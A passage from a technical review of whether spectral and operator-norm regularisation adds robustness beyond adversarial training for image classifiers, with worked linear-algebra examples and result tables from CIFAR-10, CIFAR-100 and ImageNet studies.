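| CIFAR-10 | + penalty by frequency search | 80.8 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 59.1 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | + penalty by frequency search | 55.2 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 22.6 |

The gain depends heavily on the attack. Against the ℓ∞ attack used in training, the better penalty added 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. Against the larger ℓ2 attack, which was not used in training, it added 10.4 and 4.3. This pattern makes sense because spectral norms measure ℓ2 stretching. It suggests that the penalty mostly added a kind of robustness that adversarial training had not targeted.

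The gain on CIFAR-10 also came with a loss of 5.6 points of clean accuracy. Bietti and colleagues compared curves, but Araujo and colleagues compared single models, so a larger PGD budget alone might have produced a similar trade-off. Their baseline of 42.6% was also not strong, which left easy room for improvement. The regularised network's 45.7% is about the same as the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training alone in 2017, although the attacks and training details differ. The objective also includes a penalty on Frobenius norms, which may account for part of the gain if the baseline had less weight decay.

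The results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, don't show this trade-off. Araujo and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, with five-step PGD. At the stronger of two settings, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9%. Accuracy rose from 11.8% to 12.3% under the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, and from 16.8% to 20.4% under an ℓ2 attack of length 2. Every measure improved more at the stronger setting than at the weaker one, so an even stronger penalty might have helped further. But accuracy under the attack used in training rose by only half a point.

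Araujo and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norm of their networks at the CIFAR-10 test images, to see whether a layer-by-layer penalty changes the network as a whole. The penalty shifted the distribution of these norms and made it more concentrated, and did so more strongly when combined with adversarial training. They took this as evidence that the two methods are complementary. The shift at least shows that the penalty did more than tighten a loose bound, since merely rebalancing the layers would have left the Jacobian unchanged.

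### Tests from 2024 to 2026

These three sets of experiments are now dated. None used AutoAttack, and the best ℓ∞ result among the larger networks on CIFAR-10 was 45.7%, far below the 74% that Brau and colleagues cite for a model trained on vastly more images. A penalty that makes up for scarce data may help such a model much less.

Much of the newer work tests norm limits without adversarial training, so it doesn't measure how much they add to it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks with the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%. The network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 loses accuracy more slowly as an ℓ2 attack grows than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that clipping the spectral norms of convolutional layers improves accuracy under PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks.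 *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares standard and Lipschitz-constrained networks under three kinds of classifier. The constrained networks have lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which the paper attributes to slower convergence within 50 epochs.

Other studies combine new forms of spectral regularisation with adversarial training. *SpecFormer* (2024) penalises the largest singular values of the attention layers in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and tests the penalty under ordinary and adversarial training. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) extends the PAC-Bayes argument to the confusion matrix, which records how often the network mistakes each class for each other one, and penalises that matrix's spectral norm. This improves robust accuracy on the worst-performing class, even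 for strong adversarially trained models. The method does not limit the layer norms, so the result supports the theoretical approach more than the practice of capping them.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test of a weight penalty in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, using adversarially trained networks after pruning, which sets most of the weights to zero. They penalised the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm and found that shrinking the norms helps only up to a point, after which robust accuracy drops sharply. They argue that heavy pruning leaves some directions with almost no weight, which raises the *condition number*, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. The example layer $\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$ has a condition number of 6, and rescaling the whole matrix to meet a cap doesn't change it. Feng and colleagues therefore added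 a second constraint to keep the condition number low, and report that the two constraints together significantly improve the robustness of heavily pruned networks. Their explanation is less certain than the drop itself, because the condition number limits relative changes in a layer's output, whereas a prediction depends on the absolute margin. The drop is still a practical reason not to choose the tightest cap available, and it is consistent with Farnia and colleagues' decision to choose their cap by validation accuracy instead of by the bound.

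## The case that adversarial training already limits the operator norm

Adversarial training already includes a norm penalty, so adding a regulariser may only strengthen that penalty. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives this penalty exactly. For a deep network, a similar result holds near the training images, under conditions that practical training meets only approximately. If the built-in penalty already limits the operator norm as far as is useful, a separate regulariser would add little.

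### The penalty inside the loss of a linear classifier

Consider a classifier for two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, that computes a single score $w^\top x$ and predicts its sign. The margin is $y\,w^\top x$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$. The largest reduction within the budget is $\varepsilon$ times the *dual norm* of the weights:

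$$\lVert w\rVert_*=\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le 1} w^\top v$$

The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. The dual norm is also the operator norm of $w^\top$, treated as a matrix with one row. Since the loss falls as the margin rises, the worst attack is the one that lowers the margin most:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\text{loss}\big(y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big)=\text{loss}\big(y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\big)$$

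For a linear model, adversarial training is ordinary training with an operator norm inside the loss in place of the inner maximum. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved this for convex losses that never increase with the margin in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*.

A linear classifier with weights $w=(3,4)$ gives the input $x=(1,0)$, of class $+1$, a margin of 3. Under an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst perturbation is $(-0.06,-0.08)$, which points directly against $w$ and lowers the margin by $0.1\|w\|_2=0.5$ to 2.5. Under an ℓ∞ budget of the same size, both coordinates can fall by 0.1, so the margin drops by $0.1\|w\|_1=0.7$ to 2.3. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, rises from 0.049 to 0.079 under ℓ2 and to 0.096 under ℓ∞. Training can reduce this extra loss by shrinking the weights, or by turning them in a direction that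 gives more margin for the same norm.

In linear regression, the penalty built into adversarial training can closely resemble the one in Lasso or ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues compared ℓ∞ adversarial training with Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared error, on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As they varied the strength of each method, the two sets of coefficients were almost indistinguishable. Training with ℓ2 attacks similarly resembled ridge regression, which is weight decay on a linear model. They proved that the solutions coincide under certain conditions, such as normalised inputs, positive outputs and sufficiently small weights. However, a large enough ℓ2 budget makes every weight exactly zero, whereas ridge regression only shrinks the weights towards zero.

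### When the built-in penalty fades

The built-in penalty is inside the loss, so it weakens on well-classified inputs, as Bietti and colleagues noted. An explicit penalty added outside the loss does not weaken in this way. The table compares the extra loss from an attack with an explicit penalty of $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ for three inputs of class $+1$, using the same $w$ and $\varepsilon$ throughout.

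| Input | Margin | Loss without attack | Added by ℓ2 attack | Added by ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −3 | 3.049 | 0.481 | 0.676 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.00013 |
| Explicit penalty, any input | | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The attack adds nearly as much as the explicit penalty for the misclassified input, but over 5,000 times less for the input with a margin of 9. The two kinds of penalty therefore differ even for a linear classifier.

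Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out this difference in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the fast gradient sign method, a single-step ℓ∞ attack. They considered the explicit ℓ1 penalty too pessimistic because it keeps shrinking the weights even when the margin is good. In a multi-layer network, it also overestimates the damage an attack can do. On MNIST, they got good results by training a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on attacks with $\varepsilon=0.25$. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was already too strong at a coefficient of 0.0025, which left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

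Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, disputed the claim that the built-in penalty switches off. It fades only where the model classifies attacked inputs correctly and confidently, which a large attack budget may make impossible. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on pixels between 0 and 1. For much of the training, the loss stayed in its steep region and the ℓ1 norm of the weights kept falling as it would under an explicit penalty. Given enough steps, training always reached the same solution with or without weight decay, with about 96% accuracy on clean inputs and 71% under the attack.

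This is direct evidence of redundancy, but only for a linear model and one attack. When Galloway and colleagues changed a few pixels by a large amount, the adversarially trained model soon did no better than chance. A model trained with weight decay alone was reasonably robust to both attacks, although its accuracy under the single-step attack was only 41%. So weight decay can still protect against perturbations that adversarial training did not cover.

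Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied the opposite case, in which some linear classifier gets every training input right under every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then enlarges the weights without limit, because larger weights bring the loss closer to zero. They proved that the weights grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin per unit of ℓ2 norm.

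One of their examples has two inputs of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a budget of 0.25. Ordinary training turns the weights towards (2, 1), the direction with the largest margin without an attack. Adversarial training turns them towards (1, 0), because the attack can reduce the first input's second coordinate to zero, so a positive weight on that coordinate adds nothing to that input's margin. The built-in penalty determines the direction of the weights but not their size. An explicit penalty would stop the weights from growing, but it need not make a linear classifier more robust, since doubling $w$ changes no prediction.

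Whether adversarial training's built-in penalty is still active late in training depends on how well the model fits the attacked training data. Farnia and colleagues' AlexNet fitted nearly all of its attacked training images, so the penalty had probably faded for most of them. This may be one reason the spectral norm cap helped so much.

### Attacks as power iteration on the Jacobian

In a deep network, the Jacobian $J$ at each input takes the place of the weight vector. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, showed that an iterative attack on such a network closely resembles a computation of the operator norm of $J$. Their argument starts from the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear within a region around each input, where the same units remain active. Within that region

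$$J=W_L\,\Phi_{L-1}\,W_{L-1}\cdots\Phi_1\,W_1$$

where each $\Phi$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

Power iteration, described earlier for a weight matrix, also works for $J$, and there is no need to write the matrix out. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, compute $Jv$ by passing $v$ forward through the network with the biases removed and the pattern of active units held fixed. They compute $J^\top u$ by passing $u$ back through the network, as in ordinary backpropagation. PGD uses the same backward pass, because by the chain rule the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the input is $J^\top$ times its gradient with respect to the scores. For an ℓ2 budget the two procedures look like this:

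| Stage | Power iteration on $J$ | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $u\leftarrow Jv$, rescaled to length 1 | $u\leftarrow$ gradient of the attack's loss at the scores, rescaled |
| Backward | $v\leftarrow J^\top u$, rescaled | $v\leftarrow J^\top u$, rescaled |
| Move | none | $x\leftarrow\Pi(x+\alpha v)$ |

The only real differences are the choice of $u$ and the movement of the input. Roth and colleagues identified three conditions under which these differences disappear:

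- The whole ball of allowed perturbations lies within one linear region, so $J$ is the same at every point the attack visits.
- The step size $\alpha$ tends to infinity, so the projection always returns the input to $x+\varepsilon v$, and only the latest direction counts.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the scores of the clean and the perturbed input, instead of the classification loss.

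Given these conditions, the change in the scores after one step is exactly $\varepsilon Jv$. Its rescaled version is the $u$ of power iteration, so the next step of the attack is also the next round of power iteration. Their Theorem 1 states that the training objectives then coincide as well, for budgets in ℓp and distances in ℓq, where $p$ and $q$ are each 1, 2 or ∞:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{loss}(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_q\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{loss}(f(x),y)+\lambda\varepsilon\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_{p,q}\Big]$$

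Here $\lVert J\rVert_{p,q}$ is the operator norm for ℓp inputs and ℓq outputs.

The earlier matrix $\text{diag}(3,\,0.5)$ illustrates the correspondence if it is treated as a whole network and attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. A first perturbation with equal coordinates moves the scores a distance of 0.215. The gradient of this distance points almost entirely along the first coordinate, so after one very large step and a projection, the perturbation is about (0.09996, 0.0028) and moves the scores by 0.2999. Dividing these distances by the budget gives 2.15 and 2.999, the same estimates of the spectral norm that power iteration gave before and after one round.

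The theorem covers adversarial training in which the objective keeps the loss on the clean image and adds the attack as a separate term, whereas the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only the loss on the attacked image. For some pairs of norms, such as an ℓ∞ budget with an ℓ2 distance, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard. In those cases, power iteration and PGD can both miss the worst direction.

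### Adversarial training and a Jacobian penalty on CIFAR-10

To test the correspondence, Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They compared adversarial training with the *data-dependent penalty*, which adds the squared spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image to the loss. In practice they penalised $\lVert f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\rVert_2^2$, which was slightly more numerically stable, and computed $v$ with ten rounds of power iteration. The penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training with PGD.

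The adversarial training in these experiments did not meet the conditions of the theorem. It used the standard cross-entropy loss and ten PGD steps of ordinary size. The ℓ2 budget was 1.75 and the ℓ∞ budget 8/255, each chosen as the smallest at which nearly every attack on an ordinary network succeeded. The images were standardised, so the ℓ2 budget may not be comparable with budgets for pixels between 0 and 1. To make the comparison fair, Roth and colleagues adjusted the strength of the penalty until clean accuracy was about the same as with adversarial training:

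| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ℓ2 | Data-dependent spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 93.5% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 96.3% | 91.8% | 91.3% |

At these settings, the two methods were equally robust to ten-step PGD attacks on both networks. Their accuracy was similar across a range of attack budgets, not just the one used in training. On the seven-layer network, clean accuracy was 82.9% when training with ℓ∞ attacks and 83.0% when penalising the matching operator norm.

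Roth and colleagues then computed all the singular values of the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer, instead of only the largest, at 200 test images and attacked versions of them. Both methods greatly reduced the singular values compared with ordinary training, while the layer-by-layer penalty of Yoshida and Miyato had almost no effect on them. Attacks on trained networks aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors and less with the others, as the theory predicts. This alignment weakened as the perturbations grew and the network became less linear along them.

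The experiment most relevant to redundancy mixed adversarial training with an operator norm penalty. Roth and colleagues trained several networks from scratch, each with less weight on the adversarial examples and more on the penalty than the one before. If the methods were complementary, an intermediate mixture should beat either method alone. Roth and colleagues reported no such advantage and took the results as further evidence that the methods are equivalent. But because the experiment reduced adversarial training as it increased the penalty, it did not test whether adding the penalty to full-strength adversarial training helps.

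Three NeurIPS 2020 reviewers questioned how far the theorem applies. One doubted that perturbations of, say, 8/255 would usually stay within a single linear region. Another objected that the condition would have to hold throughout training, and that practitioners prefer cross-entropy to an ℓq distance. The third thought one dataset was too little evidence.

The experiments partly answer the objection about large budgets. Roth and colleagues measured how far each network departed from its linear approximation as the input moved away from a test image. The adversarially trained and penalised networks remained nearly linear up to the training budget, even in the direction of an attack. The region around the data in which the same units stay active had also grown. This evidence satisfied the referee who had raised the doubt about realistic budgets. But it comes from finished networks, so it doesn't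 show how well the correspondence holds early in training. The step size seems to matter less. Robustness rose at first as the PGD steps became larger, then hardly changed, even for very large steps.

### From equivalent to redundant

When the theorem holds, adding an explicit penalty on the same norm is equivalent to increasing the strength of adversarial training. Adversarial training already contributes $\lambda\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_{p,q}$, so an explicit penalty of $\mu\lVert J\rVert_{p,q}$ makes the total $(\lambda\varepsilon+\mu)\lVert J\rVert_{p,q}$. With $\lambda=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\mu=0.05$, this is identical to adversarial training with $\lambda=1.5$ and no explicit penalty. The penalty can still appear to help if the baseline's strength was too low, so a fair test must also tune the baseline's strength or budget. The best training budget need not match the attack used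 in testing, and Ribeiro and colleagues found such mismatches even in linear regression.

In linear regression an added penalty can even have no effect at all. Suppose that a model must predict $y=1$ from a single input of length 1, and let $a\ge0$ be the weight along that input. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and an explicit penalty of $0.1a$, training minimises

$$\big(|1-a|+0.1a\big)^2+0.1a$$

The minimum is at $a=1$, where it is without the explicit penalty. If the budget is zero, the same penalty moves the minimum from 1 to 0.95. Here adversarial training makes the explicit penalty redundant because the adversarial loss has a sharp corner where the model fits the data exactly, and a weak penalty cannot move the weights away from it. For models with more parameters than training examples, Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training gives the smallest-norm exact fit for every budget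 up to a threshold. Ridge regression and Lasso approach this solution only as their penalties tend to zero.

The argument that an explicit penalty is redundant is weaker with cross-entropy loss. The ℓq distance in the theorem depends on $J$ however confident the network is, but the penalty built into cross-entropy training fades on confidently classified images, as in the linear case. An explicit Jacobian penalty stays active on those images, so it could still help. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reports that adding a Jacobian penalty to adversarial training on MNIST reduced the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 0.141 to 0.0301. However, a smaller Jacobian improves robustness only if the margin does not shrink as much. Johansson and colleagues warn that some earlier explanations of why Jacobian penalties protect against attacks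 can be misleading.

Cross-entropy training also differs from the theorem in the directions it penalises. Imagine a network with two classes and the Jacobian

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has weight rows (10, 0) and (10, 1). Its spectral norm is about 14.2, because moving the first coordinate raises both scores by ten times as much. That movement leaves the margin unchanged, since the margin depends on the difference between the rows, which has length 1. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would ignore the first coordinate, whereas a penalty on the spectral norm would mainly suppress it. The penalty is not redundant here, but most of its added effect does nothing for robustness.

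The theorem does not cover limits on the layers' weights. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect around inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. A cap on the weights does limit the network around those random inputs. Roth and colleagues argued that a global regulariser mainly affects these empty parts of the space, where a good classifier may need sharp transitions between classes. The cap's additional effect may therefore be of little use for images that resemble the training data.

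Adversarial training may also change the layers' singular values. In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020), 56-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with stronger attacks mostly had a narrower spread of singular values within each layer, which is also the aim of an orthogonality penalty. This result is hard to compare with that of Bietti and colleagues, who found that the product of the layers' spectral norms rose as the PGD budget increased. The largest singular value can rise even when the spread narrows, and their network had no batch normalisation, so the overall scale of its weights mattered more.

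The choice of norm also limits the argument. The theorem shows that ℓ∞ adversarial training penalises an operator norm for ℓ∞ inputs, which is not the spectral norm. For $w=(3,4)$ the ℓ∞ operator norm is 7 and the spectral norm is 5, but for an image with 3,072 values the ℓ∞ operator norm can be up to 55 times the spectral norm. Two networks equally sensitive to ℓ∞ attacks may therefore differ greatly in sensitivity to ℓ2 attacks. The larger gains that Araujo and colleagues reported against ℓ2 attacks fit this pattern.

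### Larger budgets and curved networks

The theorem assumes the network is linear for all perturbations within the budget, so the equivalence should weaken as the budget grows. An ImageNet comparison in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) shows this. They trained Swin transformers, a kind of vision transformer, using only clean images and a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times this norm, so the penalty is a linear approximation to adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255.

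| Test budget, ℓ∞ | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% | 0.42 |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% | 1.18 |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% | 4.54 |

The penalty achieved over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with about 63% of the computation and slightly higher clean accuracy. Roth and colleagues had expected less from a gradient penalty. They had argued that a single gradient approximates the leading singular vector too poorly to protect against iterative attacks. The small differences at 1/255 and 2/255 may understate the advantage of adversarial training, because training at those smaller budgets might have done better.

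The penalty's success depended on a smooth activation function. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 with ReLU, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely improved. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, which is smooth, the penalised network nearly matched an adversarially trained one in both clean and robust accuracy. Penalising the gradient at the clean image limits it throughout the surrounding ball only if the gradient changes slowly there. Adversarial training works on points throughout the ball, so it can also correct places where the gradient changes abruptly.

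Explicitly linear methods reach a similar limit on MNIST. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a regulariser that computes perturbations from a linearised network, without gradient steps on the input. It matches three-step PGD training for ℓ2 budgets up to 2% of the input's length and 40-step PGD training up to 1.2%, but falls behind at larger budgets. Both comparisons support the view that adversarial training already achieves most of what a penalty on clean images can, while the penalty cannot fully replace adversarial training at larger budgets.

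## The case that layer norms are the wrong quantity to limit

Most norm regularisers limit the weights of each layer separately, but whether an attack succeeds depends on how the whole network behaves near one image. A layer's norm may be a poor measure of that behaviour. One can drastically change the layer norms of a trained network without changing any of its predictions, and adversarially trained networks often have layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. If layer norms are only weakly related to robustness, limiting them should add little to adversarial training.

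### Changing the scale without changing a decision

The earlier two-layer example showed that smaller weights can lower the margin and the Lipschitz constant in the same proportion, which leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged. The true robust accuracy need not change either. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000 divides every score by 1,000, so the order of the classes stays the same for every input, clean or attacked. A small Lipschitz constant or a small last-layer norm is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself. In a ReLU network without biases, the same is true of a small norm in any layer, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the final scores by that constant.

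This argument applies to a finished network, but training depends on scale because the usual losses do. The logistic loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3 but 0.692 at a margin of 0.003, which is hardly better than a coin flip. Without a limit on the norms, training can lower the loss simply by enlarging the scores. Limiting the norms means that training must lower the loss mainly by turning the weights towards directions that give more margin for the same norm.

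An experiment by Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, suggests that this difference matters. They trained fully connected networks while holding the Frobenius norm of every layer at a fixed value. Networks trained with larger fixed values were less robust. Rescaling a finished network would not have changed its robustness, so the scale must have affected which weights training found.

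### Batch normalisation and the weights before it

The cancelling effect of batch normalisation, mentioned earlier, makes the scale of a layer even less informative. For each feature $z_i$ that a layer produces, batch normalisation computes

$$\hat z_i=g_i\,\frac{z_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+b_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and training adjusts the gain $g_i$ and the shift $b_i$. Once training ends, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are constants, so the layer just multiplies each feature by $g_i/\sigma_i$ and adds a constant. Take a convolution that stretches its input by up to 3, followed by normalisation with a gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Together they stretch by up to $3\times\tfrac12=1.5$. If a regulariser halves the weights of the convolution, the standard deviation falls to 1, and the two layers still stretch by up to $1.5\times1=1.5$.

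*LOTOS* (2024), which describes a method for training robust ensembles of networks, reports that earlier work handled this problem by ignoring the batch normalisation layers, removing them, or changing their parameters directly. Ignoring them does not help to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. Limiting each convolution together with its normalisation layer works better in practice, but the available method is only approximate. *LOTOS* therefore studies the effect of the Lipschitz constant on networks without batch normalisation.

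The main experiments supporting layer-wise limits mostly avoided this problem, either by omitting batch normalisation or by including it in the penalty. Practitioners shouldn't expect the same results if they add a spectral norm penalty to the convolutions of a standard residual network but leave its normalisation layers unpenalised.

### Exponential growth with weights of norm 1

Batch normalisation can also make a network unstable when every weight matrix has a small norm. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved this for a deliberately simple network. Its input is a whole batch, written as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and has spectral norm 1, and then rescales each column to length 1. There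 are no activation functions. For every depth $m$, there are orthogonal weights for which the network's Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$L\ge C\,e^{\kappa m}$$

with positive constants $C$ and $\kappa$ that do not depend on the depth. The weight norms alone would suggest a Lipschitz constant of 1.

A small example shows how the growth happens. One batch contains the examples (1, 1) and (0, 0.001), and another contains (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the batches are 0.001 apart. Each layer rotates the two features by 30 degrees and then rescales each feature to length 1 across the batch. After the first rotation, the two old features partly cancel in one of the new ones, which has a length of about 0.37. Rescaling enlarges this feature, and the small discrepancy it contains, about 2.7 times. The angle between the two feature columns roughly doubles at each layer in the first batch, while the columns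 in the second batch stay identical.

After ten layers, the two batches are about 1.15 apart, more than 1,000 times their original distance. With 20 layers and a starting distance of 0.000001, the distance would grow by a factor of over a million.

The proof by Soleymani and colleagues relies on the same kind of pair. One batch is rank-deficient, meaning that some combination of its features is always zero, and the other is very close to it but has full rank. Normalisation gradually spreads out the features of the full-rank batch, while the other stays rank-deficient. The effect is more than a change of scale, because when they added a linear classifier on top, an exponentially small perturbation changed the prediction for an input with a substantial margin. They also proved a version for ReLU networks.

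This is a worst case. In the simulations, the specially constructed pairs moved apart exponentially with depth, but for random pairs of nearby inputs the ratio of output distance to input distance hardly grew. The weights were also chosen to produce the effect. In the theorem, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are computed from the batch itself, whereas a deployed classifier normally uses stored values. The result therefore shows that small weight norms cannot guarantee stability in a normalised network, but not that trained classifiers are this unstable.

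Soleymani and colleagues found some evidence of the effect in practice. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured how a pretrained 56-layer residual network with batch normalisation responded. Noise that changed only the singular values of an image, and so introduced no new directions, did much less harm than pixel-wise noise of the same energy. This fits their explanation, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, and they did not study adversarially trained networks.

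### The steps from a layer norm to a successful attack

The most direct challenge to norm regularisation is Liang and Huang's (2020) *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*. They describe the usual argument as three steps: large layer norms lead to a large global Lipschitz constant, which leads to a large local constant near the data, which lets a small perturbation change the prediction. They argue that the first two steps are unreliable.

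The product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant $L$, but $L$ can be far smaller. Liang and Huang gave an extreme example. Let one layer be $\text{diag}(1000,\,0)$ and the next $\text{diag}(0,\,1000)$. Each has norm 1,000, so the bound is a million. But each layer deletes the coordinate that the other keeps, so the output is always zero and $L = 0$. This network is useless as a classifier, but it proves that large layer norms do not guarantee any lower limit on $L$ above zero.

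The local constant can in turn be far smaller than the global one. Liang and Huang proved that a network can have 100% robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. Their construction starts with a perfectly robust classifier and extends it to inputs far outside the range of real images. The function is extremely steep there because it changes value across a gap that can be arbitrarily narrow, but no attack within the budget can move a real image into that region.

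A perfectly robust classifier exists if images from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so that the balls of allowed perturbations do not overlap. Liang and Huang cite measurements by Yang and colleagues showing that CIFAR-10 meets this condition for budgets much larger than attacks normally use. But this doesn't show that training tends to find networks that are steep only where steepness does no harm.

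Liang and Huang also argued that a global limit can reduce accuracy. For example, no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can closely fit $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches a magnitude of 4. This is a problem in regression, where the output must match a number. A classifier only needs the right order of scores, so it could use $1/(4x)$ instead and make the same decisions. The scale argument therefore weakens both the case for Lipschitz limits and this objection to them. A limit can still reduce accuracy in practice, because the training loss depends on the scale of the scores.

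### Norm decay and its effect on robust accuracy

To test whether smaller norms help, Liang and Huang first worked out a fast way to compute two of the operator norms of a convolutional layer. Let $K_{i,j,k,t}$ be the weight that connects input channel $j$ to output channel $i$ at position $(k,t)$ of the kernel. The operator norm for ℓ∞ inputs and outputs is

$$\lVert\text{conv}\rVert_\infty=\max_i\sum_{j,k,t}\lvert K_{i,j,k,t}\rvert$$

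The ℓ∞ norm is the largest sum of absolute weights that contribute to any one output value, and the ℓ1 norm is the largest sum of absolute weights that multiply any one input value. The ℓ1 norm depends on the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. For a one-dimensional kernel (1, −2, 3) with a stride of 1, all three weights multiply each input value away from the edges, so the ℓ1 norm is 6. With a stride of 2, either the 1 and the 3 or only the −2 multiply an input value, so the ℓ1 norm is 4. The ℓ∞ norm is 6 in both cases.

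These sums require far less computation than a spectral norm. For a large kernel, Liang and Huang computed the ℓ1 norm 100 times in 0.024 seconds, while computing the spectral norm 100 times by power iteration took 255 seconds. They treated the norms that are faster to compute as substitutes for the spectral norm. In theory the two can differ by a factor as large as the square root of the matrix's dimension, but in their runs the ℓ1 norms stayed almost constant when they held the spectral norms fixed.

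Their regulariser, *norm decay*, adds the average of these norms over the $N$ layers to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert W_i\rVert_p,\qquad p=1\text{ or }\infty$$

The gradient of each norm is +1 or −1 for the weights in the largest sum and 0 for the others. After an update, a different set of weights may have the largest sum, so the gradient can jump. The algorithm smooths the gradient by averaging it with those from earlier steps.

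Liang and Huang trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. They compared norm decay with weight decay and with singular value clipping, which lowers every singular value above a threshold to that threshold. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or 8/255, all the networks had a robust accuracy of almost zero, so they had to reduce the budget to 1/255 to see any differences. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at that budget, using the strongest regularisation in their main comparison.

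| Network | None | Weight decay, 10⁻² | Clipping at 0.5 | ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻² | ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

All 16 regularised networks were less robust than the same network without regularisation, by about 8 points on average. Weight decay raised clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points on every network, so poor generalisation cannot explain the loss of robustness it caused. The largest drop in the table, from 37.0% to 20.0%, came from penalising the ℓ∞ operator norm, which is the right norm for an ℓ∞ attack, so a mismatch between norms cannot explain all of the losses either.

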